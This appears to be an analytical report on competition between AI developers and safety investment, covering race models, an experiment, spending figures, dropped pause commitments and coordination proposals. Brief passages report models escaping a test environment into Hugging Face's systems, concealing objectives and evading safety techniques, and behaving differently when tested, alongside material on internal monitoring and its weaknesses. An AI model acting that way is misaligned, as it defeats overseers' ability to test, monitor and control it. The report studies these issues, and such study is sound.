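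The 69-month figure is also somewhat doubtful. Compute would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, so 0.06% of it at the end would be more than all the compute a developer had at the start. Developers might not keep buying chips at that rate for nearly six years if their models were improving slowly. If compute grew more slowly, the same research share would take much longer.

### More companies and cheaper compute

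In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute, so adding developers increases the total. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies. As the number of companies grows in that model, they move resources from safety to speed, and the danger rises.

They also find a critical number of companies, above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it. A company might prefer that nobody built AGI but still want the prize if it expects a rival to create the same danger anyway. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number.

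Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when compute gets cheaper. In their model, a developer's safety, measured as the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, is

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ, where performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as it gets more capable.

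Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of safety are 9 to 1, which means a 10% chance of disaster. Cheaper compute then leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 11.7%, even though the developer has doubled its safety budget. When competitors are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues checked this on many numerical examples but didn't prove it.

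Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. It is probably low for simple tasks such as refusing to insult people, since better models follow instructions better. It could be much higher for detecting that a very capable model is deceiving its testers. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a developer is becoming safer, unless we also know how much harder it has become to make its models safe.

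Their results also complicate the argument that careful people should be at the frontier. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, partly because the rivals cut back on safety to keep up. Investors who put cheap money into a careful developer could have the same effect.

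A breakthrough in safety might not help as much as its inventors hope. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which everybody learns how to make AI safer, but the systems companies deploy are just as risky because companies use the improvement to push performance further, much as better brakes can lead people to drive faster. In Gan's work, developers give back only about a quarter to a third of the benefit when safety research gets more productive. This offsetting effect should also be weaker for companies already close to the best performance they can achieve, since they have little room to improve.

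### When rivals can respond to each other

The developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, but real developers can watch their rivals and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that do this. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate whatever the companies do. If the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

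Suppose a company's profits grow by 20% a year when it races at full speed and shrink by 10% a year when its rival does. The yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level. Both companies start exactly at that level. Their formulas then give:

| Outcome | Safety advances half as fast as the companies can | Safety advances 90% as fast |
|---|---|---|
| The companies won't keep to the safe pace | Risk below 5% a year | Risk below 1% |
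| They may race or keep to the safe pace | 5–10% | 1–2% |
| Racing regardless of the danger no longer pays | Above 10% | Above 2% |

Selfish companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government if the danger is high enough, because a disaster would cost them their own profits. Faster progress in safety also helps, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. But companies that start far beyond the safe level may race anyway, because safety would take too long to catch up.

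In the middle row, both companies would usually be better off at the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. AI executives talk as if they were in this position. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

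In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness makes restraint easier. A company that can hide its internal models for a while has more reason to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues got the opposite result because the teams in their model learned how strong their rivals were, chose their precautions once and couldn't respond to cheating. A developer can relax when it knows that a rival has kept its promise to hold back, but it can become reckless when it knows that the rival is close behind. Outside inspectors might therefore help by checking the promise without publishing the test scores.

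Better monitoring can still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart, and each company suspects its rival might be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company can wait for the other to stop first, knowing it will find out quickly. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes worthwhile again.

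### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best response to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

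In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

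These rules imply the following average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both choose Safe | Both choose Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60%, a player does best by copying the rival, as in the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's model. At 90%, two Safe players earn more than eight times as much as two Unsafe ones. Yet participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe.

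Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and people who liked risk in a separate test weren't significantly more likely to choose it. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

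The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and falling behind raised them. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

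Every group had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real developers have more reason to be reckless, because others can bear some of the harm, but they also have safety staff, lawyers and years to think. The experiment is decent evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, but much weaker evidence about how often a real company would choose it.

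### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies safer, if an unsafe product loses them customers or money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its AI in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a penalty. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency can do more training with its own data before competing for customers.

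An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, partly by taking customers from its competitors. The industry as a whole doesn't gain when customers switch agencies, so Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Gan's model, developers also try to take business from each other, but by being faster, so the same motive makes them less safe.

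The developer at the top of the chain may spend too little on safety. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save ten agencies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the developer can recover only 40% of those savings through higher fees, it earns $800,000 and loses $200,000 overall, so it won't do the training, even though the industry would be $1 million better off with it. Each agency could train its own chatbot instead, but each would then pay for work that the developer could have done once.

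In the main version of the model, only the agencies pay for accidents. Tsoy reports that making the developer liable leads to a similar result, presumably because the two sides can adjust the fee to reflect who pays. A legal minimum for safety does increase safety spending, but a very strict minimum could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophes. It also works best when the person harmed is a customer who can go elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims and not on the company. It warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to them.

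Courts could make developers pay for some of this harm, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of the cost even if courts worked perfectly, so they would have no financial reason to worry about the rest.

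## What developers spend on safety under competition

No frontier developer appears to publish a yearly safety budget in dollars. Listed American companies must report their total research spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Safety spending would also be hard to separate from product development, because training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

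### The few figures that exist

The most useful number is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. If the other $6.5 billion went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $390 million of compute in those six months. That would be 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue and 4.4% of its compute spending, close to the 5% that Gan assumed for developers in a race.

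Anthropic's real safety effort is probably larger than the compute figures indicate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures, repeats Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Someone who reads a model's answers for signs of deception, for example, draws a salary but uses very little compute. However, Anthropic itself decided which work to count as safety.

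According to the same report, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of work by Anthropic's own AI agents each week, and people review roughly the 50 most worrying, or one in 2,000. This takes little staff time, but it depends heavily on the system putting the right 50 at the top.

According to a figure published by OpenAI, its new system for monitoring its riskiest internal work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI hasn't said what share of its compute the system covers. If the share were a tenth, OpenAI's total compute bill would rise by 2%.

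The data on staffing are even poorer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Fortune in August of that year that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. This is one former employee's count, and it excludes people who work on everyday misuse. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable figures for money, staff or compute.

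Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort 378 papers and blog posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. In this count, safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, and that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence of spending, and Finke himself called the connection dubious.

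There are too few figures on safety spending to show directly whether competition has raised or lowered it. Most of the evidence comes from cases in which a developer made a promise and then had to decide whether to keep it.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

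The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's amount is less than 1% of what it will have in three years.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

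Competition is only part of the explanation. Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November and lost most of his influence when Altman returned. Chips were also scarce across the industry. But a promise of compute matters most during a shortage, since a company with idle chips gives up nothing by lending them to its safety researchers. OpenAI evidently thought its products needed the chips more.

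### Shorter testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for more than six months before releasing it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's newest models, and that the company was hurrying to keep its lead. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

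OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. This is reasonable, because software can run thousands of test questions on a model overnight. Developers also release models much more often than in 2023, and a small improvement needs less checking than a completely new model. However, automated tests cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. Finding a new one can take a person weeks of experimenting, and a shorter schedule leaves less time for that work.

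### Safeguards that depend on a competitor's

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and check that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. There is no public sign that it has used the clause.

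The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for making a certain poison from a competitor's model, a strict filter on ChatGPT does little to prevent poisonings and mostly hinders chemists with legitimate questions.

The argument is much less convincing for accidents. Suppose each of two developers has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, so adding the second developer nearly doubles the risk. The clause also lets each company use the other's lapse to excuse its own.

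### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the best-known promise to put safety before speed. It committed Anthropic to pause if the company lacked the safeguards that a model's level of ability required (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, and its announcement describes the replacement (Anthropic, 2026).

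| | Earlier policy | Version of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model outgrows its safeguards | Anthropic pauses | No automatic pause |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | Required, but mostly left undefined | A plan for Anthropic, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| Status of the safety goals | Firm commitments | Public targets that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reporting | One early safeguards report, in May 2025 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

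The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished.

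Anthropic also said that governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

The company has mentioned pressure from rivals, though its announcement doesn't list it as a reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, it argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the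 weakest protections would set the pace.

TIME also reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This matches Armstrong's race model, in which only a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win. The promise commits the company to much less if it is slightly behind, or believes it is.

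Another possible explanation is financial. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month and sent regulators its draft prospectus about three months later, and new shareholders would probably dislike a rule that could halt the company's main project. The dispute with the Pentagon is a less likely cause, even though Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the day the new policy appeared. Two days later, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance, which a company generally retreating from its principles would have been unlikely to do.

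As far as is publicly known, the old commitment had never forced Anthropic to pause, so removing it changed little at first. But a promise to stop matters only when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where that would happen. Together with Kaplan's remark, this is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens promises a company makes alone. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

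Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to outside reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

### Developers that accepted a cost

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. In July, models that it was testing for hacking skills had broken out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

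OpenAI's compute for 2026 costs roughly $1 billion a week. If a tenth of its chips had stood idle for the two weeks, the pause would have cost about $200 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because OpenAI ran smaller jobs during the pause. The lost time could have mattered more than the idle chips, but OpenAI's business revenue doubled that quarter.

OpenAI probably paused partly to repair its security after an embarrassing break-in. Another break-in might have brought lawsuits, or an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. This shows that a company can have selfish reasons to slow down once a danger becomes visible. Anthropic said it saw no need to pause, so OpenAI's example didn't immediately spread.

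Moonshot gave up a measurable amount of its model's hacking ability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate.

Moonshot had a practical reason to do this during training. It planned to publish the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out filters the developer adds afterwards. Removing knowledge is harder to undo, although a determined user can still train some of it back in.

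Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33%, and the new model was still a very capable hacker. It also led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, which suggests the company lost little commercially. Moonshot may have been thinking of governments too, since an open-weight model that is too good at hacking could lead to restrictions in China or make American companies afraid to host it.

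Anthropic's nine-week delay in releasing a Mythos-class model to the public probably cost more, though chip shortages and good publicity may also have influenced the decision. None of these developers gave up its place near the front of its market. They seem willing to accept a delay of weeks or a loss of a few points on a test for the sake of safety, but there is no example yet of one accepting a lasting loss of position.

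### What outside reviewers found

Outsiders have begun to check whether safety spending reduces danger. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

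METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

If METR is right, Anthropic's own research is removing the main thing that has protected it so far. Holding safety spending at 6% of research compute would then be safe only if that spending produced much more protection each year. The review also reflects well on Anthropic, which let critics see material it could have kept secret.

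The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades developers more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

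The three companies at the top also build some of the most capable models, so the index doesn't support the idea that developers win by neglecting safety. Perhaps leaders have more money to spend on safety, or perhaps they attract more staff who insist on it. Money can't be the whole explanation, because xAI has one of the largest data centres in the world and still failed. The grades depend on published policies and openness as well as technical work, so they don't measure how safely any particular model behaves. The institute also organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and a less worried organisation might have given higher grades.

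The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. If its models behave well only when they detect a test, a developer can therefore spend more on testing each year and learn less from it.

### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that risk warnings fill about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages. The company says its models could act harmfully at scale without anyone directing them, and that they have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline" as a result. Amodei has separately put the chance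 that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%.

Prospectuses routinely list many dangers, so the warnings alone don't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. Amodei's estimate is better evidence of that, because he had no legal obligation to give one. Mowshowitz, who thinks the prospectus understates the danger, points out that it mentions the threat to human survival only briefly.

The company also warns that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have roughly $700 billion of capital, according to the insurance broker Aon. If an AI system did $10 trillion of damage, the loss would be about 14 times that capital. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

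Insurance ordinarily helps make companies careful. An insurer inspects a factory and charges more if it finds faulty sprinklers, so the owner saves money by fixing them. If no insurer will cover a dangerous training run, Anthropic doesn't face a higher premium for carrying one out.

A 1957 law gives the owners of American nuclear power stations a financial reason to worry about each other's safety. Each station must carry a set amount of insurance, and if an accident at one costs more than its insurance covers, all the owners must contribute. No such scheme exists for AI, and insurers would find one harder to price because they have decades of data on reactors and almost none on frontier models.

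### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology leaders signed a safety accord at the White House. The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

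1. The company sets up internal controls on its frontier models.
2. Its own staff monitor whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews both sets of findings.

Companies already handle their accounts in much this way. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to maintain financial controls, have outsiders check them and give an independent board committee oversight of the auditors. But financial auditors work to detailed common standards, while AI auditors have no agreed standard, and METR's review shows how uncertain even a well-informed outsider can be. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can also go to prison, whereas the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties.

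Trump's AI "constitution" places no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei told reporters the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Auditors may also lack independence. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern about some evaluators' close ties to developers, with whom they also share investors and funders. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, and could lose future access if its reviews are harsh. Mills adds that newer models reveal less about how they reach their answers, which makes them harder to audit.

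Still, the accord could be useful. A board that has received an auditor's written warning can't later claim ignorance in court, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. In October a government body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks in hacking and biology and the risk of losing control of AI, and asked Emil Michael of the Pentagon to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

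### Proposals to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for developers to coordinate a slowdown and use the extra time for safety research. Anthropic won't slow down alone, but it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would check figures such as the share of compute it uses for safety, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

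A slowdown would benefit a company near the front, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. But Anthropic's business plan also depends on speeding up its own research, so a real limit would set back that plan. Its willingness to admit inspectors before anyone else agrees to is some evidence that the proposal is sincere.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, has a more detailed plan. It would require each developer to reserve minimum shares of its compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see, limit which models it uses for its own research, and stay under a monthly ceiling on risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares ways to free up compute for the extra safety work. It finds that taking compute only from customers, mostly early on, can reduce danger nearly as much as also taking it from capability research.

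Any such agreement needs a way to detect cheating. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job that runs on their chips, classify it and publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. A developer could cheat by labelling a capability experiment as safety work, and Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could withstand that. They think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a developer that had ignored the limit, but the error would be roughly as large as the entire share of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety.

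American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back their products normally break the Sherman Act of 1890, which allows prison sentences and lets injured customers claim triple damages. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

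Courts have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. Such an agreement would have harmed the public. A slowdown in AI could also be very profitable for developers, who would save billions on research, use more of their chips to serve paying customers and worry less about a rival's next model. These are the usual benefits of a cartel, even if the developers' aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

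Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Developers can generally share information about security flaws, publish their compute shares and let in auditors, because this doesn't restrict what they sell. They can also lobby jointly for a law that slows them all down. To let developers agree among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI, Congress could exempt them from competition law, or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used that power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

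Both routes need the government's help, and Trump has said that he won't slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote in September. An American exemption wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so developers would probably accept a long slowdown only if China agreed to a similar one and each country could check the other's compliance.
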